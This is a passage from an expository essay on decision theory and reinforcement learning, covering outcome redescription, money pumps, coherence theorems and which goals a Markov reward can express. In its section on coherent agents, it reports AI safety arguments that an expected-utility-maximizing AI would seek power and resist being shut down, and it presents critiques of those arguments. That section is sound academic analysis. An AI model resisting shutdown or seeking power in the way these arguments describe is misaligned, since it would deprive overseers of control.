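Menus can also matter because of what people learn from them. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This violates alpha too. Bossert and Suzumura explain it by supposing that he likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and cocaine least. He learns from the offer of cocaine that he can't have tea in a drug-free house. His beliefs about the house change but his ranking of outcomes doesn't, so the theorist doesn't need a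 separate outcome for each menu.

For the apple, Bossert and Suzumura keep the original options and add a norm, which lists the options a person may not choose from each menu. Her choice then has to be at least as good as every permitted option. If the norm forbids taking a lone apple, a guest who prefers apples to nothing is consistent when she leaves it. They allow any norm that always permits something, though they don't endorse every such norm. A theorist could therefore explain any choices by supposing that the norm forbids everything the person didn't take from each menu, so he needs evidence, apart from the choices he wants to explain, that she follows the norm.

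### Why any behaviour can maximize utility

The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem about descriptions of outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle. But Maurice says that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down the mountains, and not if he had turned down Rome. If we count these as two outcomes, he has a consistent ranking:

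home when offered Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home when offered mountaineering

We can do the same for someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A for no reason at all. We treat each option as a different outcome on each menu, then give a utility of 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to whatever the person refused:

| Menu | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A when B was refused | B when A was refused |
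| B or C | B when C was refused | C when B was refused |
| C or A | C when A was refused | A when C was refused |

No outcome appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. The method also works for longer menus, and for behaviour over time if each outcome includes everything that happened before it. Any behaviour therefore maximizes some utility function. Broome called this the emptiness problem, because transitivity no longer rules out any behaviour. The utility function is also useless for prediction. We can't use the one in the table to predict what the person would choose from a menu of A, B and C, because each option on that menu would be a new outcome.

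Transitivity still applies to the new outcomes, but it now concerns comparisons that nobody can observe. Maurice's ranking places "home when offered Rome" above mountaineering, but nobody can offer him a choice between the two, because if he stayed at home he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome. As with Savage's impossible acts, this is a bigger problem if preferences are dispositions to choose than if they are judgements.

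### Limits on redescription

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response is to accept that people's choices cannot violate expected utility theory, and use the theory to organize what we know about their beliefs and desires. The alternative is to restrict how finely a theorist may distinguish outcomes. In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that some restriction is unavoidable, because a theorist who can interpret consequences freely can always make a choice satisfy the axioms. A theory of rational choice therefore has to examine how people evaluate consequences as well as whether their preferences are consistent.

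Broome proposed two restrictions. The principle of individuation counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The requirement of indifference lets the theorist distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but the agent must be indifferent between them unless there is such a difference. If looking like a coward is not a good reason for Maurice to care which offer he turned down, he is irrational on either proposal. Under the first, his two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, so his preferences form a cycle again. Under the second, they can be different outcomes, but he ought to be indifferent between them, and he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom. Both proposals allow the dinner guest's choices, assuming that rudeness is a good reason to prefer one apple to another.

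Broome used these proposals against moderate Humeans, who follow David Hume in holding that any preference is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. They can't accept a rule that requires Maurice to be indifferent between two particular things. But Broome argued that without such a rule, they have to count every pattern of choice as rational. Mamou replies that decision theory assumes that the description of a problem contains everything relevant to the agent. Humeans can therefore demand an accurate description without criticizing anyone's preferences. This is a reasonable defence of Humeanism, but it doesn't explain how we find out what is relevant to the agent.

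The philosopher James Dreier suggested asking whether Maurice cares about the relation between mountaineering and staying at home. His choices are rational if he does, but not if he never noticed the cycle or noticed it and didn't care. One sign that he cares is that he would prefer "home when offered Rome" to mountaineering if he could somehow choose between them.

Mamou thinks this test can fail someone whose choices are reasonable and pass someone for the wrong reason. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem reasonable, but she fails the test because she prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she enjoys the relief of having escaped Rome more than she enjoys skiing. She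 passes, but that preference doesn't explain her choices. The right question for Mauricette is whether she prefers Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, and we know to ask it only because we already know why she turned Rome down.

Dreier's proposal therefore relies on information about motives, at least for choosing which preferences to test. Broome's relies on a standard of what people may reasonably care about. That standard is unsuitable for defining the motives people actually have, because someone with a strange but sincere aversion to turning down mountaineering would count as inconsistent. Philip Pettit thought that the theory must be supplemented with everyday psychology, since people are moved by the properties of an option. For example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight but doesn't want to disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. Going to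 the cinema with her would satisfy both desires.

Dietrich and List's theory describes each option by the properties the agent perceives in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being an apple. Others depend on the menu, such as being the last apple, or on the situation, such as being a guest. The theorist still has to make assumptions about the agent's motives, but can make them explicit by stating which properties may count as reasons.

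The Encyclopedia also mentions a restriction based on how well a description balances simplicity against fit with the agent's other attitudes. This may be the best option for someone who wants to start from preferences alone. A rule against taking the last of anything is simple, and it predicts that the dinner guest will leave the last biscuit too. If we instead describe a separate outcome for every menu, we can predict nothing. But how simple a description is depends on the vocabulary. "The last apple" seems simpler than "an apple on a menu of two" because we have a word for the property people care about.

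### Deriving states and outcomes from choices

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, try to avoid choosing the outcomes beforehand. They point out that real options, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", don't come with a list of states and outcomes. In their theory people rank simple programs, built from basic actions and from tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. If the basic actions are taking an apple and taking nothing, and the test is whether there is more than one apple, the dinner guest's programs include:

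- Apple: take an apple.
- Nothing: take nothing.
- Polite: if there is more than one apple, take one. Otherwise take nothing.
- Reverse: if there is more than one apple, take nothing. Otherwise take the apple.

The main axiom, cancellation, compares collections of programs. However many apples there are, one of Polite and Reverse results in taking an apple and the other in taking nothing, and the same is true of Apple and Nothing. So if the guest likes Polite at least as much as Apple, she must like Nothing at least as much as Reverse, since both comparisons depend only on what she does when there is a single apple. In general, if two collections contain the same actions the same number of times under every combination of answers to the tests, she can't prefer every program in one collection to its counterpart in the other.

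Blume and colleagues prove that a person's preferences among programs satisfy a version of this axiom if and only if there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent those preferences by expected utility. If the preferences are complete, one probability function and one utility function are enough. Otherwise the representation needs a set of probability-utility pairs, much as in the theory of incomplete preferences. Some preferences do not fit the theory. For example, a guest who strictly preferred both Polite to Apple and Reverse to Nothing would violate the axiom.

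But the proof also shows that the derived outcomes need not mean much. It begins by treating the basic actions as outcomes whose value may depend on the state. For the guest, taking an apple is better than taking nothing if there are two apples and worse if there is one. The proof then redefines the outcomes so that each has the same utility in every state, as we did when we separated the last apple from other apples. Because this is always possible, Blume and colleagues conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the chosen outcomes.

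The probabilities are uncertain too. Suppose someone ranks four plans from best to worst: always take the bus, take it only if it rains, take it only if it is dry, and always walk. Even if we settle on "bus" and "walk" as the outcomes, any probability of rain above one half fits this ranking.

The language of tests also affects who counts as consistent. Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% preferred radiation when the figures showed how many of 100 patients would survive, and 44% did when equivalent figures showed how many would die. Blume and colleagues can represent someone who switches treatments when the description changes as maximizing expected utility, provided she doesn't realize that "90 live" and "10 die" mean the same thing. If she takes their equivalence for granted, the same switch violates the axiom. We therefore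 have to know how she understands the words to decide whether she is inconsistent.

A sequel, *Language-based Decisions* (2021), describes outcomes in the same language as the tests. Each basic action makes some sentence true and leads from one state to another. The theorist therefore cannot invent outcomes that the agent has no words for, but still has to assume what the agent's language is. If that language can express "home when offered Rome", Maurice's choices can still be consistent.

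### What a money pump needs

Coherence arguments seem to offer a way to test preferences without asking anyone about their motives. They extend the money pump argument for transitivity to the other axioms, and hold that violating any of them exposes an agent to a sure loss. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked and £300 in cash, and will pay £10 to swap any plan for one he prefers. A travel agent makes him three offers:

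| Offer | Plan if he accepts | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Swap mountaineering for Rome | Rome | £290 |
| Swap Rome for staying at home | home | £280 |
| Swap home for mountaineering | mountaineering | £270 |

He has the same trip as before and £30 less, and after ten rounds he will have no money left.

Like the drinker with her thousand cups of coffee, he can escape this simple money pump by looking ahead. He will accept Rome but refuse to give it up, because if he did, he would end up paying for the mountains again. A convincing money pump has to work even on people who look ahead. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with such arguments for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

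Every version also needs a description of the outcomes. The travel agent's offers leave Maurice worse off only if he cares about nothing except his final plan and the money he has left. If he enjoys changing his mind and thinks £10 is a fair price for each change, he is no worse off. Grace (2021), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares someone like Maurice to an airline passenger who buys a return ticket. The passenger ends up where she started with less money, but she doesn't worry that the airline has exploited her.

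Most people with Maurice's preferences would be annoyed to find that they had paid £30 for nothing, and for them the money pump is a good reason to reconsider. But we can't use it to find out which differences between outcomes matter to someone, because we have to know that already to say that the person has lost.

### Do coherent agents have goals?

Some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. They argue that such systems will avoid sure losses and therefore maximize expected utility. They often add that an expected utility maximizer would pursue goals, seek power as a means to them and resist being shut down.

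In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximizing expected utility doesn't imply having goals in any ordinary sense. A creature that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. In Grace's restatement, any observable behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, so we can't predict from the fact that something does so how it will behave, including whether it will behave as if it had goals. The dispute is about more than the word "goal". Not every behaviour is dangerous, so a property that every behaviour has can't be what makes an AI system dangerous.

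Shah's argument applies the emptiness problem to machines, and it is logically correct. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace looks for a connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior in how agents change as they become more coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives an example. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop a strong desire for the particular sequence of purchases it has been making. Such creatures would tend to stay much the same, with fewer internal conflicts,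 and would probably look more goal-directed.

Other defenders of coherence arguments reply that developers train AI systems by rewarding results, so training would eliminate a habit of paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. Both replies are plausible, but they are claims about how agents change and what developers reward, and no representation theorem implies them. Both also depend on treating the relevant outcomes as things like balls and finished tasks rather than whole sequences of events.

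### Are there coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the theorems that AI safety researchers cite for the claim that an agent will be liable to choose a worse strategy over a better one unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He found that none of them states this:

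- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey link axioms to representations and don't mention losses.
- Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. They place no conditions on preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

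Money pump arguments have the right conclusion, but they aren't theorems. They rely on assumptions about how agents behave, and Thornley thinks one of these is probably false. Suppose Ana can't compare the job in London with the one in Lyon, even if the Lyon job's pay rises by £50. She has an offer of the Lyon job at the higher pay and swaps it for the London job, since she doesn't prefer the Lyon job. She then swaps the London job for the Lyon job at its original pay, since she doesn't prefer the London job either, and ends up with £50 less than she was first offered.

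However, nothing in her preferences forces her to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down Lyon with the extra £50, so she will refuse Lyon without it and keep the London job. He argues that this policy never requires her to act against a preference if she knows what offers are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences. It could do so only if everything she might later get were worse than something she had turned down earlier, but she would have foreseen this and not turned that option down. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid every money pump for completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her.

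One critic replied to Thornley that by the same reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved that the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem hold everywhere. Thornley answered that he was using other writers' definition of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem meets it. He is right about what the theorems state. As the critic says, a theorem can be useful even if its assumptions don't always hold, but then researchers who apply coherence theorems to AI systems need to argue that those systems will have complete preferences.

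Shah's objection that everything maximizes expected utility is compatible with Thornley's objection that a sensible agent need not, because the two describe outcomes differently. Thornley keeps the list of options fixed, and on that list Ana has no utility function because she can't compare the two jobs. Shah allows utility to depend on everything that has happened so far, so some utility function fits whatever Ana does, including her refusal of the lower-paid job in Lyon because she once turned down £50 more.

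## When preferences can be written as a reward function

A utility function that may depend on everything an agent has done can fit any behaviour. Reinforcement learning normally uses a much more restricted function, a reward function written by a designer, and the agent learns to collect the highest total reward it can. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of rewards.

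This reverses the order of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who started from preferences and derived the numbers. In reinforcement learning, the rewards usually come first, and the agent should prefer the course of action with the higher expected reward. The hypothesis implies that a designer who starts from rewards can still express every goal. To test it, we need to define "goal" without mentioning rewards.

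Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on how we define a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that it is true if a goal is a single policy that specifies an action for each state. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't. This is as uninformative as giving a utility of 1 to whatever someone chose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a goal as a preference relation and works out exactly which preference relations a reward function can represent.

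### Preferences over histories

In this set-up, an agent repeatedly observes something and then acts. An observation and the action that follows it make up a step, and a history is a finite sequence of steps. A goal is a preference relation over lotteries whose prizes are histories. This definition doesn't involve the environment, which only limits the histories the agent can bring about.

Bowling and colleagues also need a way to get from preferences over histories to preferences over policies. In a given environment, a policy produces a lottery over one-step histories, another over two-step histories, and so on. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its lottery is always at least as good as the other's, even if it was sometimes worse before then.

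They then apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to lotteries over histories. These axioms give every history a utility, so the reward for a further step can be defined as whatever that step adds to the utility, and the rewards will add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for the same step may then depend on the agent's entire past, which neither the agent nor an observer may be able to remember. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom.

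### Temporal γ-indifference

Write t·A for the lottery in which step t comes first and lottery A follows. The new axiom requires that every step t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

The formula compares differences in value without stating the values themselves. Ramsey did this with even chances to show that two differences are equal, and unequal chances can show that one difference is a multiple of the other. The axiom therefore requires that putting t in front of two futures shrink the difference in value between them to γ(t) times its former size, where γ(t) may depend on t but not on the futures.

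If γ(t) is 1, step t doesn't shrink the difference. Suppose t is a day of waiting, and Ana has an even chance of a splendid holiday or a dull one. She much prefers the splendid holiday, but she doesn't mind whether the wait would come before the splendid one or the dull one. If γ(t) is 0, nothing that happens after t matters, as at the end of a game.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a Markov reward function r and a discount function γ such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has a utility of 0, and for every step t and history h:

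u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The proof is short:

1. The four lottery axioms provide a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. Choose the one that gives the empty history 0. Only the unit is then left to choose.
2. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
3. In the fifth axiom, let A be the history h and B the empty history. The two sides must have the same expected utility, so after multiplying by 1 + γ(t), u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

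Conversely, if utility has this form, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A. The expression therefore has the same value for A and B, and rearranging gives the axiom.

Applying the equation repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum. For three steps, the sum is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is a constant below 1, this is the discounted sum that most reinforcement learning programs maximize. If γ is always 1, it is a plain total. The agent's preferences determine which form the sum takes, and they also determine r, apart from the choice of unit.

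### Building a reward from Ana's answers

Suppose every step is a day on which Ana eats one piece of fruit. An apple day is a and a pear day is b. Give no days at all a utility of 0 and a single apple day a utility of 1. We can then ask her three questions:

1. What chance of two apple days, with nothing otherwise, is as good as one apple day for certain? She says 5/9, so u(a·a) = 1 ÷ 5/9 = 1.8. Since u(a·a) = 1 + γ(a) × 1, γ(a) is 0.8.
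2. What chance of an apple day is as good as a pear day? She says one half, so r(b) = 0.5.
3. What chance of two apple days is as good as an apple day followed by a pear day? We can predict this answer. By the theorem, u(a·b) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, so the chance must be 1.4/1.8, or 7/9.

If she gives any other answer to the third question, no Markov reward represents her preferences. For example, if she says 5/6, then u(a·b) is 1.5, so the pear keeps its full value after an apple, while a second apple loses a fifth of its value. That would be natural if she gets bored with apples. A γ(a) of 0.8 can describe impatience, because it makes everything after today count for less, but it can't describe boredom with a particular food, such as apples or curry.

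Bowling and colleagues turn this method into an algorithm. It places each step t, and the history t·t that repeats it, between the best and worst of these short histories, then calculates γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If t is exactly as good as nothing, the formula divides by zero, but we can still find γ(t) by comparing t followed by an apple day with an apple day alone. The algorithm also assumes the axioms hold. It would produce a reward function for the Ana who is bored with apples, because it doesn't include the third question.

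### Goals that no Markov reward fits

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A designer may give a learning agent a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and the paper gives examples of each that no such function can express. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same expected discounted reward and every other policy has less.

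Suppose there are two states, and Bob starts in the left one. Alice accepts only the policy that keeps him there and has him take the first action if he is ever in the right state. Another policy also keeps him in the left state but has him take the second action in the right one. Bob never reaches the right state, so both policies always earn the same reward. Alice's goal violates the assumption Bowling and colleagues use to get from preferences over histories to preferences over policies, which implies that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. The assumption is reasonable if only results matter. But Alice might care what Bob would do in an emergency even if none ever happens, just as we might care that Tony would have paid for the Christmas fair if his neighbours had.

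Their other case has the same structure as this errand. A guest visits two friends in turn and should take wine to one and flowers to the other, but either friend can get the wine. Let w₁ and f₁ be the rewards for taking wine or flowers to the first friend, and w₂ and f₂ the rewards for the second. The acceptable plans earn w₁ + f₂ and f₁ + w₂, and the unacceptable ones earn w₁ + w₂ and f₁ + f₂. The two acceptable plans have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This is still true if the rewards from the second visit are discounted.

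This goal violates temporal γ-indifference because flowers are a better second gift than wine if the first gift was wine, but a worse one if it was flowers. The axiom allows the first gift to shrink the difference between the two second gifts but not to reverse it. If the second observation showed what the first gift was, a Markov reward function could assign reward to flowers after wine and to wine after flowers.

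*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if the set contains all the policies that choose from a fixed set of permitted actions in each state, and no others. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because a policy that starts north and later turns east takes only actions that some acceptable policy takes in the same place, so it would be optimal too. No Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy either, because always playing rock would do just as well.

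Such failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Their algorithms find a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise report that none does. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. A reward that produces the right behaviour in one environment may therefore reflect that environment as well as the goal.

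### Limits and aversion to variance

Designers often want an agent to do as well as possible at one thing while keeping another within a limit. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári suggested that problems are more often than not easiest to state this way, and used such goals to challenge the reward hypothesis.

Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible on average while producing no more than 10 grams of soot on average. Any lottery over trips that meets the limit is better than any that exceeds it.

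| Trip | Earnings | Soot |
|---|---|---|
| A | £5 | 0 g |
| B | £10 | 20 g |
| C (stay parked) | £0 | 0 g |
| D | £7 | 10 g |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi makes the trip or stays parked. With A, the taxi earns £2.50 on average and produces no soot. With B, it earns £5 on average and produces an average of 10 grams, which is allowed, so B is now better. This reversal violates independence. The goal also violates continuity. D is better than A, and A is better than B, so continuity requires some mixture of D and B to be exactly as good as A. No such mixture exists, because giving B any chance at all breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than A, while giving it no chance leaves D, which is better than A.

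Bowling and colleagues add that such goals are inconsistent over time. Before the toss, the best plan is to make trip B on heads and stay parked on tails. But once the coin lands heads, B is certain to break the limit, so A looks better. They think this kind of consistency is much harder to reject than independence. As in Allais's problem, one can reply that the taxi should keep to its plan. This reply makes most sense for a large fleet, where half the taxis do stay parked.

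Bowling and colleagues conclude that these goals don't always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". That is consistent, but a firm that keeps to a soot limit has a purpose in the ordinary sense. Their theorem therefore establishes which preferences a Markov reward can represent, but not whether all goals are preferences of that kind. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly accepts the theorem but questions how far the reward hypothesis applies to living things, whose ultimate goal it takes to be surviving long enough to replicate.

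Risk causes a different problem, because penalizing it can make the best choice depend on what the agent has already received. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 on the toss of a coin and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its score is the mean of its total minus four times the variance of that total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, so its score is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, so the variance is 0 and its score is 1.

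Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and suggest including the first payment in the state. But a penalty for variance also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, and a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0. If we mix each evenly with a total of 0, the first mixture scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and the second still scores 0, so the ranking reverses. A designer could write a reward with memory that makes the best policy optimal, but even a reward that depends on the whole history could not reproduce the full ranking, because expected utility always satisfies independence.

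Memory is enough when a goal violates only the fifth axiom, as in the errand example. Another such goal is maximizing the chance that a total ends up within a certain range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents that keep track of a running total, which lets them pursue such goals.

For other goals, researchers have abandoned single-number rewards. A taxi that ranks outcomes by safety, and by earnings only when safety is equal, has lexicographic preferences, like the man with his water and wine. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such agents. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proved that, except in degenerate cases, Markov rewards with several components can pick out any set of policies that don't randomize.

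More flexible objectives can be harder to optimize. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and argues that none is both at least as expressive as all the others and easy to optimize with current techniques. Markov rewards may therefore remain popular because programs can maximize them, whether or not they fit what people want.

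### Other routes to a reward

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues builds on two earlier ones, which show more directly where the reward and the discount come from. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also start from lotteries over histories, but add an axiom they call memorylessness, under which a future that is better than another is still better when the same past comes before both. For any step t, the utility of a future and the utility of t followed by that future must then rank all lotteries over futures the same way. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, the second utility must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the first. The constant is the reward for t, and the multiplier is the discount, which Bowling and colleagues write as γ(t).

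This multiple can be greater than 1. If Ana's first apple makes her want more fruit, she might find one apple day only as good as a 40% chance of two. Then u(a·a) is 2.5 and the multiple is 1.5. Memorylessness allows this, but temporal γ-indifference doesn't, because γ can be at most 1. Temporal γ-indifference does allow γ to be 0, which memorylessness rules out by requiring that the future still matter after every step.

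Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add two stronger axioms. Additivity fixes the multiple at 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness requires that only the start and end of a history matter, so utility is the value of the final state minus the value of the initial state. A chess player who cares only about the result could satisfy this axiom, but a gymnast could not, because judges score the whole routine.

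Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar formula with an agent that ranks pairs of a state and a policy rather than histories. He objects that a history leaves out what could have happened. If someone took a dangerous road and arrived safely, we can judge either the outcome or the decision, and the history doesn't determine which. Pitis uses seven axioms, including the four for lotteries. Of the other three, one makes the agent indifferent to actions it will never have the chance to take, which rules out Alice's preference about the state that Bob never reaches. Another requires the agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it acts. He also assumes that preferences don't depend on the past. The discount may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less.

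Pitis's main example is a walker on a cliff with three paths, who can jump down to a lower path but not climb up. Walking forever along the low, middle and high paths has utilities of 100, 0 and 50, respectively. No reward function with a fixed discount factor fits both these utilities and the ones Pitis assigns to routes that include jumps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give two of the paths values of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order.

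Yet for any fixed discount below 1, Pitis can construct a reward function that makes the right policy optimal. This reward function is wrong only in how it ranks the other policies. As a result, an agent that doesn't find the best policy may prefer the worse of two imperfect ones. An agent can also behave perfectly even if its rewards misrepresent its preferences.

Pitis admits that there is no obvious way to observe preferences between his pairs, because an agent only chooses between policies from the state it is in. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) builds on his theorem but applies the lottery axioms only to chance events outside the agent. This allows for agents that choose to randomize, which they would never have a reason to do under the ordinary axioms.

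### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from rules for combining it with other rewards, and that meaning is a preference relation. Two different reward functions can therefore represent the same preferences, as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

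They point out that, without further commitments, a preference relation doesn't determine a reward function. We also have to decide how rewards combine across time and across possible outcomes. Ana's original answers show why:

| History | Utility | Discounted sum | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| apple, apple | 1.8 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 1 + 0.8 |
| apple, pear | 1.4 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 1 + 0.4 |

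The second apple earns a reward of 1 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second, but her preferences are the same under both. The first rule has the advantage that the reward for an apple never changes. Her preferences don't determine how rewarding the second apple really was.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how a designer can add rewards for progress without changing which policies are optimal. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for running faster than the day before. She must also penalize herself for getting slower, or she could collect rewards forever by slowing down and speeding up again. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, such additions leave the ranking of all policies from a given starting point unchanged. But they change how the agent ranks finite histories, because a history that ends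 with the runner in good shape gains value. A theorist can therefore learn less about an agent's rewards from how it ranks policies than from how it ranks histories.

This view suits constructivists, who already regard utilities as a way of describing preferences. But it leaves out that rewards also change the agent during training. As Abel and colleagues noted in 2021, a reward can both define a task and help the agent learn it. Two reward functions that define the same task may guide learning very differently. Abel and Ho recognize this kind of difference and count ease of computation among the reasons to choose one notation over another.

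They leave open whether a theory of goals should begin with rewards or with preferences. Rewards are easier to compute with, but starting from preferences lets us ask whether any reward fits before we choose one, as in the third question to Ana.

### What the derivation takes as given

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues answers part of the question about motives, since it derives a reward function from preferences without assuming one. But it relies on four earlier choices:

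- The set of histories. Someone has to decide what counts as an observation. If Ana's observations include what she ate the day before, a pear after an apple and a pear after a pear become different steps, and a Markov reward may fit her boredom after all. With enough memory in each observation, the fifth axiom rules out very little. It then also applies to histories that could never happen, such as one in which she eats a pear and the next day remembers an apple.
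- The step from histories to policies. Suppose one policy gains 1 and loses 1 on alternate days, while another gains 0.5 on the first day and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, the first is ahead after every odd day and behind after every even day. On the rule that Bowling and colleagues use, neither is at least as good as the other, although Ana can compare any two histories. Pitis uses a different rule for endless futures.
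- Expectation over chance. The lottery axioms guarantee that averaging utilities can represent the preferences, but they don't make it the only possible rule. Goals such as the soot limit don't satisfy them in the first place.
- Summation over time. Temporal γ-indifference guarantees that a discounted sum of Markov rewards will work. It is a substantive claim about the agent, which someone who wants variety will violate.

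The first choice matters most for defining motives because it brings back the problem of how finely to describe outcomes. A reward that depends on yesterday's fruit might describe boredom or only reproduce a pattern, and we can't tell which from Ana's ranking of histories.

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to preferences held by someone other than the agent. A designer, Alice, ranks histories of her own observations and sends the agent, Bob, rewards that reflect this ranking. If Alice's preferences satisfy the axioms, the resulting reward function represents what she wants from Bob. Bob's own preferences may differ, even after he has learned to earn the reward.

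## What must be assumed to infer a motive from behaviour

The reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts from a ranking of every possible history, but someone watching a person, an animal or a program has only a record of what it did. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that the agent could be maximizing. Economists had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that both assume the agent is rational and struggle because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

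Inferring an agent's reward is harder than copying its behaviour, but the reward can be used to predict what the agent would do in new circumstances. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there is little past data on how people would react to a lower tax. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and used the estimates to simulate a lower tax. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16–24%.

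### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Any behaviour is optimal under at least two reward functions. One gives zero for every experience, which makes all policies equally good. The other gives 1 for doing whatever the agent already does, which is uninformative. A theorist can exclude both by stipulation, but that still leaves many rewards that look like sensible accounts of what someone wants.

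Suppose Ana has a free day and decides each hour whether to spend the next one at her desk or in the park. She always goes to the park and stays there. A reward an hour later counts 0.9 times as much, and for simplicity the day never ends. Here are three reward functions that make her policy optimal:

| Move | Likes the park | Likes arriving, hates leaving | Dislikes her desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| desk to desk | 0 | 0 | −1 |
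| desk to park | 1 | 10 | 0 |
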